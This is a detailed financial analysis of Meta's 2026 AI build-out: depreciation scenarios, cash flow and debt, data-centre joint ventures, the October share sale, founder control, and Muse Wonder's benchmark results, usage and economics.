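As an illustration, take capex of $140 billion, the middle of Meta's range for 2026. Suppose 60% of it buys servers, which Meta writes off over five and a half years, and 40% buys buildings, which it writes off over 25. The yearly charge is

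$84 billion / 5.5 + $56 billion / 25 = $15.3 billion + $2.2 billion = $17.5 billion

For 2025, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $200.97 billion and costs of $117.69 billion, which left operating income of about $83.3 billion. If the new machines and buildings earned nothing, the annual charge on a single year's capex would equal 21% of that income and recur for five and a half years. After tax at 16%, roughly Meta's current rate, the charge would be $14.7 billion a year, or about $5.70 a share, and Meta would still be very profitable.

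The 60/40 split is close to the mix of what Meta already owns, which is 61% servers and network equipment. At the end of 2025 it had, at original cost, $98.0 billion of servers and network equipment, $55.6 billion of buildings and $8.3 billion of improvements to leased space, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. The server share of new spending may well be higher, since Meta scraps old servers and keeps old buildings. At 75% servers, the yearly charge would be $20.5 billion. The 25-year life for buildings is an assumption, but using 20 or 30 years would change the yearly charge by only about half a billion dollars.

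How long the servers last matters much more. Meta's latest half-year extension of their estimated useful life added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, or $1.00 a share, without any change to the machines, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. If AI servers are worth running for only four years, the yearly charge in the illustration rises to $23.2 billion, and at three years it rises to $30.2 billion.

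One year's capex also understates what failure would cost, because Meta plans to keep spending. At $140 billion a year, each year's purchases would add another charge before Meta had finished writing off the earlier ones. The combined annual charge would be $35 billion in the second year, $52.5 billion in the third and $87.6 billion in the fifth, which is more than Meta's operating income for 2025. After that, the server part would level off at $84 billion, because Meta would finish writing off old servers as fast as it added new ones.

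That is not a forecast, since the ad business will probably grow and would use some of the machines, and Meta would surely stop buying before it had wasted five years of capex. But the sum shows what Li had reason to fear. Meta can absorb one bad year fairly easily. The danger is that it takes several years to find out that the products don't work, or finds out early but has already signed contracts for the next few years. The sum covers only what Meta buys, so rent on leased data centers and cloud capacity would be extra.

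Meta has not yet deducted most of the cost from its profit. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $50.9 billion on capex and recorded $12.4 billion of depreciation. It doesn't start depreciating a data center until the site is in use, and at the end of 2025 it had $50.5 billion of construction in progress. But depreciation is rising. It reached $6.36 billion in the second quarter, 46% more than a year earlier, according to Meta's July release.

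Meta could also take part of the loss at once. If a company concludes that equipment will never earn back its recorded value, it has to write that value down. Two years after buying $84 billion of servers, Meta would still have them in its accounts at about $53 billion, so abandoning them would mean a loss of up to that amount in a single quarter. The write-down would record the loss sooner but wouldn't make it larger. Meta might never have to take one, because companies apply the accounting test to groups of assets that earn money together, and the lab shares data centers with a very profitable ad business. A failed bet could instead lower Meta's margins for several years without ever requiring a write-down.

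### Free cash flow and debt

The effect on cash is immediate, and it is already large.

| 2026 | Cash from operations | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $32.23 billion | $19.84 billion | $12.39 billion |
| Second quarter | $31.86 billion | $31.08 billion | $0.78 billion |
| Third quarter | $32.79 billion | $34.91 billion | −$2.12 billion |

The third quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow in more than a decade, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, a Reuters report. Cash from operations barely changed from the previous quarter, so higher capex explains the whole decline. In the second quarter, free cash flow fell 91% from a year earlier while cash from operations rose 25%, though the headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, makes it sound like the business itself was in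 trouble.

On 30 September, Meta had $82.45 billion of cash and marketable securities and $80.92 billion of long-term debt. At the end of 2025 it had almost as much cash but only $58.7 billion of debt. It raised $24.9 billion by borrowing in the second quarter, without which its cash would have shrunk considerably. Meta also spent nothing on share buybacks in the first half of 2026, down from $22.9 billion in the first half of 2025, so shareholders were already paying for the build-out before anyone knew whether it would work.

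The fourth quarter will probably be worse. If cash from operations stays at its third-quarter level and Meta spends what its guidance implies, free cash flow will be between minus $16 billion and minus $26 billion. The holiday season usually brings in more ad revenue, which would reduce the shortfall.

### The legal charge is a separate problem

Meta's operating income fell 37% in the third quarter, to $12.99 billion, mostly because of a legal settlement unrelated to AI. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a $9.89 billion charge. Without the charge, operating income would have been $22.88 billion, 11% higher than a year earlier.

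Meta's operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the fall to the legal payments, but they account for only 15 of the 20 percentage points. The other five come from ordinary costs, which grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. AI is a large part of that increase. When Li explained a similar rise on the July call, she listed pay for technical hires, depreciation, running data centers, cloud rental and fees for using other companies' AI models.

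Net income is an even worse guide. It rose 264% because an unusually large tax expense had lowered it in the same quarter of 2025.

The settlement doesn't explain the negative free cash flow either. Meta recorded most of the cost up front but will make the payments, which could reach $18.59 billion, over about a decade. Still, Meta pays for legal bills and data centers with the same money. On the day of the third-quarter results, a judge in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the penalties will equal about 30% of its cash and securities, leaving it less to fall back on if the AI spending goes wrong.

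### Who owns Hyperion and El Paso

Meta has brought in outside investors to pay for some of its buildings. The largest deal it has described in detail is for Hyperion, a huge data center campus in Louisiana. In October 2025, shortly before the Hawaii meeting, Meta arranged $27 billion of financing with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, according to CNA's *Meta weighs big equity raising to finance AI infrastructure, FT reports*. It also filed for a bond offering of up to $30 billion that month. Meta owes the bond money directly, but the Hyperion arrangement is more complicated.

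Under the terms Meta announced, a joint venture owns the campus, with 80% held by funds managed by Blue Owl and 20% by Meta. Meta rents the finished campus under leases that run for four years at first, with options to extend. Bloomberg reported that the financing consisted of more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity, and that the borrower was a separate company set up for the purpose rather than Meta.

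No lender would put up that much for a specialized building whose only tenant could leave after four years, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta ends the leases or doesn't renew them during the first 16 years of operation, and the campus is then worth less than an agreed amount, it has to pay the venture the difference, up to a cap.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the agreed amount is $20 billion and the cap is $12 billion. Meta leaves after eight years.

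- If the campus is worth $22 billion, Meta owes nothing.
- If it is worth $14 billion, Meta pays $6 billion and the investors are made whole.
- If it is worth $5 billion, Meta pays the full $12 billion and the investors lose the remaining $3 billion.

Meta also loses something on its 20% stake in each of the bad cases. If it stays, it pays rent whether or not it needs the space. The outside investors lose money mainly if the shortfall in value exceeds the cap, if Meta leaves after the 16 years, or if Meta can't pay.

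The venture therefore protects Meta much less than an 80% outside stake suggests. Meta would be most likely to leave in an AI slump, when a giant data center in rural Louisiana would be worth the least. The guarantee would then cost Meta money in the very situation where outside investors seemed to be sharing the risk. The venture does limit Meta's loss by letting it leave at a known maximum price, and it spares Meta from paying up front for $27 billion of construction.

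The $27 billion also covers only buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and networks. Meta pays separately for the servers inside. Outside investors share the risk on the assets that hold their value best, while Meta has kept the risk on the chips, which lose value fastest.

Much less is known about the second venture. On 28 July 2026, Meta announced that it would develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas, with the asset manager BlackRock. On the next day's call, Li presented the deal as an example of the partnerships that Meta's strong balance sheet makes possible. Neither she nor Zuckerberg said in their opening remarks how ownership would be split, how long Meta's lease would be or whether Meta had guaranteed anything, so the Hyperion terms may not apply. If BlackRock's investors have no guarantee, they bear much more risk than Blue Owl's do and have presumably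 asked for a higher return.

### How exposed the lenders are

Holders of Meta's own bonds face little risk for now. The company generated $97 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026, more than its long-term debt, and its credit ratings of Aa3 and AA- are among the highest that companies get. If the investment failed, these bondholders would more likely see a downgrade and a lower price for their bonds than a missed payment.

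Hyperion's lenders depend on both the campus and Meta, though the guarantee ties most of their risk to Meta for 16 years. Landlords and cloud providers with long contracts are in a similar position. They are safe as long as Meta pays, but are exposed to the data center market when their contracts end.

But Meta can't expect all of that to remain true if it keeps adding debt at this pace. It acknowledged in an October filing that borrowing on the scale it needs could hurt its credit ratings, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Méndez (2026) reports in *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* that Meta forecasts needing "hundreds of billions of dollars" in outside funding over the coming years, and may need the first of it by fall 2026. A year earlier, Zuckerberg had contrasted Meta with labs that would be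 in trouble if investors lost interest, and although Meta is still far safer than those labs, it now needs investors too.

### The October share sale

On 26 October, Meta (2026) announced its largest-ever sale of shares. Headlines put it at $95 billion, then at $97.5 billion after Meta enlarged the offering, as in *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*. Both totals include $60 billion that Meta hopes to raise later by gradually selling new shares at the market price. It has no agreement for that part and says it may never happen. Meta priced only $37.5 billion, a little over a quarter of one year's capex.

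The offering has two parts, and Meta's pricing announcement (2026) shows how each of them moves risk from the company to the buyers.

The larger part is $25 billion of ordinary shares at $625 each. Meta sold them through forward contracts, so it gets no cash at first. Two banks arrange to borrow 40 million existing shares and sell them to investors. Meta then has until 19 November 2027 to issue 40 million new shares to the banks, for about $622.92 each, with some adjustments. If Muse fails in the meantime and the share price halves, Meta still collects close to the October price, and the investors who bought in October take the loss.

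The other $12.5 billion is preferred stock that pays 6.5%, or about $813 million, a year and converts into ordinary shares in August 2029. A holder who paid $1,000 will get 1.6 shares if the share price is $625 or less, 1.362 shares if it is about $734 or more, and a number in between for prices in between. These numbers will change when Meta issues its new class of stock. The holder would end up with $640 of stock at $400 a share, or $1,362 at $1,000 a share, plus the dividends in either case. The preferred stock is safer for Meta than a bond because the company never has to repay the $1,000 in cash.

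Shareholders absorb a company's losses before its lenders do, so the share sale makes Meta's lenders safer. In return, existing shareholders own a slightly smaller part of the company, and new ones take on the risk directly.

Three of Meta's chip suppliers, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the ordinary shares between them, and Nvidia said it would invest $3 billion. KSL reports worries that money in the AI industry is going in a circle, with suppliers financing their own customers. If Meta's plans failed, the suppliers would lose on both the shares and the orders. But $5 billion is less than 4% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, so Meta doesn't depend on their investment.

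### Who gets to decide

Meta's Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Zuckerberg owns about 341 million Class B shares and very few Class A, which gives him 60.6% of the votes and 13.4% of the company. He can therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote alone, including the election of the directors who are supposed to oversee him. If the AI spending destroyed $100 billion of Meta's value, he would lose about $13 billion and the other shareholders about $87 billion.

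Meta plans to introduce a third class of shares, Class C, with no votes, in January 2027. Shareholders will receive one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share they hold, which works like a two-for-one split. Afterward Meta can sell Class C shares to raise money, or use them to pay employees and buy companies, without reducing anyone's voting power.

Meta says it needs the new stock because of the scale of investment in AI. The other reason was that Zuckerberg told a special committee of the board he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting control. CNA reports that he also refused the committee's proposed sunset provisions, which would have turned his Class B shares into ordinary ones if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) points out that Meta's ordinary shareholders had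 no say, because Zuckerberg could approve the change by himself.

Class C does less to protect Zuckerberg's voting majority from share sales than the coverage implies. At $625 a share, Meta could sell roughly $750 billion of new Class A stock before his share of the votes fell to half, assuming he kept all his shares. Selling his own Class B shares is a bigger threat, because he loses ten votes with each one. He was considering such sales because of Proposition 40, a November 2026 California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. His bill could have reached about $12 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Meta struck a deal to keep Mark Zuckerberg in California* (2026), and Meta warned that large sales might cut his share of the votes to 53% or lower.

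Zuckerberg's lawyers told the committee that he was thinking of leaving California, and suggested that Meta create nonvoting stock to raise capital for AI (The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California*, 2026). Under the resulting agreement, he will stay in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years. He can immediately sell 20% of his Class C shares, which is 10% of his stake in the company. If he does, he will own about 12% of Meta and still have more than 60% of the votes. Restrictions on the rest lapse gradually over the eight years, as long as he leads Meta.

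Zuckerberg asked Wang whether the plan was going to work, and only Zuckerberg had to be satisfied with the answer. Li could warn and the directors could object, but nobody could have outvoted him.

### Reality Labs as a precedent

Supporters of founder control say it lets a founder pursue a vision without worrying too much about the share price. Data centers are a fair example, because they open years after the decision to build them and nervous shareholders might cancel them halfway. The special committee also cited Zuckerberg's record. Meta's stock has risen more than 1,700% since the company went public in 2012, against about 495% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Most of Zuckerberg's fortune is in Meta, so he is risking his own money as well as other people's.

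The case against giving a founder this much control is that he can be wrong for a very long time. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, said in 2022 that unhappy Meta shareholders' only alternative was to sell, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek site citing Business Insider. Many were selling, and the shares had lost more than 70% that year, largely because of Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse, his plan for virtual worlds entered through headsets.

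Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses, lost about $84 billion from 2020 through 2025, based on Meta's annual results. Meta expects it to lose another $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. In the second quarter, the division had $431 million in revenue and lost $4.6 billion.

Zuckerberg's admirers can say that he lost a fortune on a long-term bet, but that Meta survived, its shares recovered, and the work led to smart glasses that are now selling well and give Muse a device to run on. Critics can reply that the recovery came from advertising and cost cuts, and that the losses kept growing for three years after shareholders had made their opinion clear.

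In an October 2022 open letter, Brad Gerstner, whose investment firm Altimeter owned Meta shares, asked the company to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year and cut capex by at least $5 billion. He looks right about the metaverse but was probably wrong about capex, because Meta went on to earn a good deal from the AI hardware that improved its recommendations and ads. If shareholders had been in charge, they might have stopped both the worse investment and the better one, which makes the precedent harder for either side to claim.

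Reality Labs costs Meta about as much each year as the $17.5 billion charge in the illustration, so Meta has in effect already absorbed the cost of one wasted year of AI capex, and shareholders have tolerated it. Several wasted years would cost as much annually as several Reality Labs.

Meta could also cut spending on Reality Labs more easily than on AI infrastructure. Much of Reality Labs' cost is salaries and research, which a company can cut within months. Zuckerberg said in January 2026 that the division's losses would probably peak that year, and in October Meta forecast that the division would lose around $15 billion in 2027 as Meta moves money to AI. Depreciation on servers Meta has already bought would continue even if Zuckerberg quickly changed his mind about AI.

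## Whether the spending has begun to pay off

In Meta's October 2026 results release, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." He could have meant that the lab had built a good model, that people were using the product, or that the product earned more than it cost. By early December 2026, Meta had a good model that several rivals had overtaken and an agent that millions of people used every day, but it had not shown that the agent made money. The financial return Meta can show so far comes from better advertising, which was already working before Muse existed.

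The model and the product are also less closely linked than headlines make them seem. Muse gained its first ten million users while running on Muse Spark, the lab's earlier and smaller series, so the product's popularity is weak evidence of how good Muse Wonder is.

### How good Muse Wonder is

Meta released two versions of Muse Wonder on 12 October. Outside developers can build the standard version into their own software through Meta's API, according to Meta's launch announcement. The stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, is only for subscribers to Muse Code, Meta's coding tool. Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* reports that by November developers could also get the standard version through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud.

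The difference matters because most of the impressive scores belong to the version developers can't build on. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* reports the launch results on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. Muse Wonder Full came second with 56, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The standard version scored 52, just below the best models from OpenAI and Google.

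Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index, and Meta's position got worse.

| Model | Index at Muse Wonder's launch | Rebuilt index, 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56 | 50 or lower |

Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index and Gemini 4 Argon came next, so Muse Wonder Full can't have scored more than 50. The model had not changed in those two weeks, but Artificial Analysis had dropped three tests from the index and added new ones in coding and scientific research. It now takes 60% of the score from tests whose questions or answers are private.

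That could mean Meta had trained its model too closely to the public tests, a practice known as benchmaxxing. Meta raised this complaint itself at the launch and said that Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 predicted, but that only compares one Meta model with another. Another explanation is that Muse Wonder is weaker at science and coding, which make up half the weight of the new index, than at office work. The published scores fit either explanation.

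Muse Wonder does well at office work. The Full version led all the models Artificial Analysis measured on GDP.pdf, a test of professional work with long documents, though it met every requirement on only 33% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) rates the standard version at 1659 on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer office assignments, ahead of Google's new flagship at 1609 but well behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1812. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so the 153-point gap means Claude Sonnet 5.5 should beat Muse Wonder about 71% of the time.

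On a financial analysis test run by Vals, another independent tester, Muse Wonder Full scored 59.1, against 58.9 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. The standard version of Muse Wonder scored 56.6. A lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean much, and these figures come from the comparison that accompanied Meta's launch. Meta also reported a lead over Opus, 59.1 to 55.2, on the Personal Superintelligence Index, which Meta designed.

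Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the rebuilt index with 59 on 28 October, 16 days after Muse Wonder came out. By 18 November, other models had overtaken Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon third with 61, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Muse Wonder Full was therefore at least about 11 points behind third place. Neon also matched Muse Wonder Full's best result, 33.4% on GDP.pdf, and beat the standard version of Muse Wonder on AA-Briefcase.

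Vals also publishes a broader index, on which Neon came second with 70.9%, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* gives 70.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 66.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Muse Wonder Full's finance score is on a different scale, so it can't be ranked against these.

Wang's lab seems to have come close to the leaders and then lost ground within weeks, which is still a much better result than Llama 4. Meta trained both versions at Prometheus, so at least one of its giant sites has done the job it was built for. But Zuckerberg justified spending early by arguing that a company short of compute would miss the most important technology of the time, and so far the compute has put Meta among the companies trying to catch the leaders.

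### How many people use Muse

Meta launched Muse on 8 September. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the app more than 902,000 times in the next six days, according to The Business Times' *Meta’s new Muse AI app tops charts, draws strong reviews*. The older Meta AI app had 773,000 downloads over the same period after its launch. Dnews' *Η Meta απειλεί την πρωτοκαθεδρία του ChatGPT* reports that Apptopia, another research firm, estimated 2.8 million downloads of Muse in the first 12 days and 642,000 daily users on US phones.

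Meta's Muse app had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users by 1 October, according to Hutchinson's *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users* (2026). Sensor Tower later estimated 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days and 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, up 15% in a week, according to Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026). By Meta's own count, which Zuckerberg gave on the October call, Muse had reached 10 million users in the US and Canada, according to TheWrap's *For Meta, $10 Billion in Social Media-Related Legal Fees Is a Blip*.

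He also said that about a quarter of them used it on a typical day, according to Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. That works out to 2.5 million, the same as Sensor Tower's estimate. The match is reassuring but may be partly luck, because a count of app users would miss people who use Muse inside WhatsApp or on the web.

Downloads are the weakest of these measures, since Meta can increase them through advertising. Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 39% of its October advertising budget on promoting Muse, up from 23% in September. Meta can also promote the app to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. ChatGPT's app had only 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days, but it was initially available only on iPhones, and OpenAI had no social network on which to promote it.

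Muse's user retention is a better test, and the early figures were good. Sensor Tower found that 30% of new US users were still using the app after seven days and 23% after 14, compared with averages of 19% and 16% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

The German stock site aktiencheck gives a less flattering comparison in *Meta Platforms Aktie Prognose* (2026). Muse retained 73% of its users the day after they installed it, almost twice ChatGPT's share, but ChatGPT was ahead from the eighth or ninth day. Both comparisons can be true. If ChatGPT kept 25% of its users after 14 days while Claude and Grok kept 12% and 11%, the average would be 16% and ChatGPT would still be ahead of Muse.

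The latest figures are Apptopia's from November, which Head Topics summarized in Japanese in *Apptopiaデータ分析：Claude利用者でMuse併用率高く、相乗効果確認*. Four weeks after installing Muse, September's new users were about five percentage points more likely to still be using it than new users of ChatGPT or Claude had been earlier in the year. October's new users seem to be leaving sooner, though the data are incomplete. That would not be surprising, because the first people to install an agent tend to be the most enthusiastic, and an advertising campaign then brings in people who are only curious.

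Apptopia's other findings also suggest that Muse's early users are AI enthusiasts. In November, 27% of Claude's US users had also used Muse in the past 30 days, compared with 16% of ChatGPT's. People who already follow AI are not a good sample of the billions Zuckerberg wants to reach, and Muse's 2.5 million daily users amount to less than 0.1% of the 3.64 billion people who use Meta's apps each day.

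Muse's reliability could also limit how many users stay. In a trial described in Panamericana's *¿Qué se sabe de Muse?*, it booked an appointment and arranged a trip by email, but recommended two places that had been closed for years. Amazon blocked Muse from its store, and the tester had to enter her details by hand at Target.

Meta is also limiting Muse's release because, Zuckerberg told investors, the agent needs so much compute that offering it worldwide will take time. It reached the UK on 24 November, still running on Muse Spark, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026). So far, Meta has too little compute for Muse, which supports Zuckerberg's decision to build early, provided that serving the people waiting for it proves worthwhile.

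### What Muse earns and what it costs to run

Muse is free within limits. Heavier users can pay $20 or $100 a month for a larger weekly allowance. Meta has reported no revenue figure for Muse. Citigroup estimates that Muse will bring in about $27 billion of extra revenue by 2030, according to *Meta Platforms Aktie Prognose*, but the article does not make clear whether that is one year's revenue or the total up to then.

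Subscriptions alone would have to grow enormously to pay for the data centers. If the machines and buildings from one year of capex depreciate by $17.5 billion a year, as in the earlier illustration, Meta would need about 73 million people paying $20 a month to cover that charge, before the cost of electricity or staff. This is a harsh test because the advertising business uses many of the same machines, but it shows why Meta wants other ways to make money from Muse.

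Shopping is the most advanced of them. More than a quarter of Muse's weekly users have shopped with it, and Zuckerberg says the average purchase is over $200. He wants Meta to take a share of each sale. If a quarter of the three million weekly users each bought one $200 item a month, they would spend $1.8 billion a year. A 3% share would earn Meta $54 million, so even quite successful shopping would bring in very little at Muse's current size.

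Whether the spending pays off also depends on what Meta's AI products cost to run. An agent such as Muse uses far more compute than a chatbot answering a question, because it runs a virtual computer on which it opens websites, fills in forms and checks the results. Li expects this "compute intensity" to raise serving costs over the next year, despite the more than tenfold gain in efficiency she forecast in October.

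An example with invented figures shows how both can happen.

| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 2.5 million | 50 million |
| Tasks per user per day | 4 | 8 |
| Cost per task | 20 cents | 2 cents |
| Total cost per year | $730 million | $2.92 billion |
| Cost per daily user per year | $292 | $58 |

Each task costs a tenth as much, but Muse does 40 times as many, so the total bill is four times as high.

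Revenue might not grow fast enough to cover the bigger bill. Suppose 5% of daily users pay $20 a month and Muse has no other revenue. It would earn an average of $12 a year per daily user and lose $700 million in the first year and $2.3 billion in the second, even though Meta had met its efficiency target. To break even in the second year, it would need another $46 per daily user from shopping, advertising or other sources.

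That amount is conceivable, since Meta earns about $69 a year in advertising per daily user of its apps, at its third-quarter rate. Zuckerberg thinks Muse could eventually earn more per user than Facebook or Instagram, according to wallstreet-online's *Meta liefert starke Zahlen*. If he is right, Muse would be profitable in this example. But Facebook's users mostly look at posts and ads, which are cheap to deliver, while Muse's users give it work to do, so those who use it most could cost the most to serve.

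The efficiency target looks ambitious but possible. On 9 November Meta released Muse Ember, a small model for the repetitive parts of an agent's work (*Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model*, 2026). Meta estimates that Ember costs $0.14 per task on Artificial Analysis's tests, against $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3, making it about 17 times cheaper. But a small model can't do everything. If Ember did 80% of Spark's work, the average cost would fall to $0.59 per task, about a quarter of Spark's. A tenfold saving from this change alone would require Ember to do about 96% of the work. Ember doesn't need to do that much, because Meta can also save money with newer chips and better software.

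### How investors judged the spending

Investors reacted badly to Meta's AI spending in October 2025. On 29 October, after Meta warned that expenses would grow much faster in 2026, its shares fell 7.7% in after-hours trading, according to The Independent's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025). Freedom Bunker puts the eventual fall at 11%.

Meta's shares fell about 8% after its July 2026 results. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan cut his price target from $725 to $640 but kept a neutral rating, as dpa-AFX's *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026) reports. A price target is an analyst's estimate of what a share will be worth, usually in about a year.

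Muse then made investors more optimistic. On 21 September, with the app at the top of the US download charts, Meta's shares rose 11%, their biggest one-day gain since April 2025. Mark Mahaney and colleagues at the investment bank Evercore ISI wrote that "Meta has a hit on its hands" and that its $200 billion of AI investments "have not been in vain". They expected Muse to bring in revenue from advertising, subscriptions and a share of sales. These were strong conclusions to draw from an app that was 13 days old, though Muse did continue to grow.

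Meta's shares rose after hours on the October 2026 results, but the reported gain varied with the time of the report. It was 2% in wallstreet-online's report and more than 5% in Gerut's. The shares reached $748.80, about 7% above the day's close, then lost almost all of that gain when Li said that expanding Muse would need significant investment. Muse had raised the shares in September, before investors heard what it would cost.

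Some analysts were more impressed than the market. The brokerage Susquehanna raised its price target from $650 to $850 the next day. JPMorgan raised its target again on 26 October, in a note that IT-Times' *Meta im Fokus* (2026) linked to plans to make money from Muse sooner. But before the results, Melissa Otto of S&P Global had written that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would produce returns for shareholders.

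After Meta sold new shares at $625, about 10% below the price just before the results, the stock fell further, closing at $560.84 on 20 November. Morgan Stanley cut its price target to $720 on 23 November, and JPMorgan cut its target from $940 to $775 the next day, though both still recommended the shares. Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Is Down 24% From Peak* quotes JPMorgan's view that 2027 expenses and capex "are the overhang". The bank expects Meta to spend $255 billion on capex in 2027, about 78% more than in 2026.

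JPMorgan also observed that the shares were back to their price before Muse came out, which meant they included little or no value for the lab's models and new products. It called this an attractive buying opportunity. But investors may think Muse is worth a good deal and expect the extra spending and the new shares to cost them about as much.

JPMorgan's optimism doesn't depend on Muse either. The bank forecasts revenue of $315 billion in 2027, up 23%, before any extra income from new AI products, according to Onvista's *JP Morgan senkt das Kursziel von 900 auf 775 Dollar* (2026). Capex on the scale JPMorgan expects would equal 81% of that revenue. An analyst can therefore recommend Meta's shares for the strength of its advertising business without believing that the bet Zuckerberg described has paid off.

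### Whether agents could weaken advertising

If Muse succeeds, it could also hurt the business that pays for it. Meta earns money when people scroll through its apps, see ads and buy things. Someone who tells an agent to find running shoes for under $200 may never see an ad for shoes, and an appealing photo gives software that compares prices no reason to pick one pair over another.

Amazon, which makes money from ads in its search results, has already had to deal with this. In September it blocked Muse from its store. By late November the companies were negotiating Muse's return and disputing both the display of search results and the advertising revenue, according to another aktiencheck article, *Meta Aktie Prognose* (2026). Meta's shares rose 3.4% on the day of the report and Amazon's fell about 3%. If Amazon is worried about agents that skip its ads, advertisers on Instagram have some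 reason to wonder whether agents will skip their ads too.

Meta is probably less exposed to AI agents than Amazon or Google. People who search for shoes have already decided to buy some, and an agent can easily take over from there. Much of Meta's advertising shows people things they weren't looking for, and an agent can't buy what its user doesn't yet want. Ads and agents can also work together, since someone who sees a product in an Instagram ad can have Muse buy it. A Meta executive says Muse already increases advertisers' sales, though Meta has an interest in saying so.

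When Muse does replace an ad, Meta would need a large commission to make up for the lost revenue. Suppose a shoe shop pays Meta $20 in advertising for each $200 sale. If Muse makes the sale without an ad and Meta keeps 3%, Meta earns $6 instead of $20. To earn the same $20, Meta would need a 10% commission, and the shop would have to agree to pay it.

Meta could instead charge shops to have Muse recommend their products, which would bring the advertising back. But an agent that takes money from sellers is less useful to buyers, and analysts at Bank of America think privacy and trust will help decide how many people adopt Muse. Meta has promised not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems. That should reassure users, but it also stops Meta from targeting ads with some of its best information about what people want to buy.

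The case for building Muse anyway is that Meta can't prevent shopping agents by not making one. Anthropic announced its own agent app, Claude Duet, on 21 October. If people are going to shop through agents, Meta would rather lose some advertising to Muse, where it can charge a commission, than to Claude, where it earns nothing.

Meta's results don't yet show whether the spending has begun to pay off. The number of ads Meta showed grew 10% in the third quarter, down from 14% a year earlier and below the 12.3% analysts expected. Muse is very unlikely to have caused the slowdown, because it was available for only the last three weeks of the quarter and to a tiny share of Meta's users.
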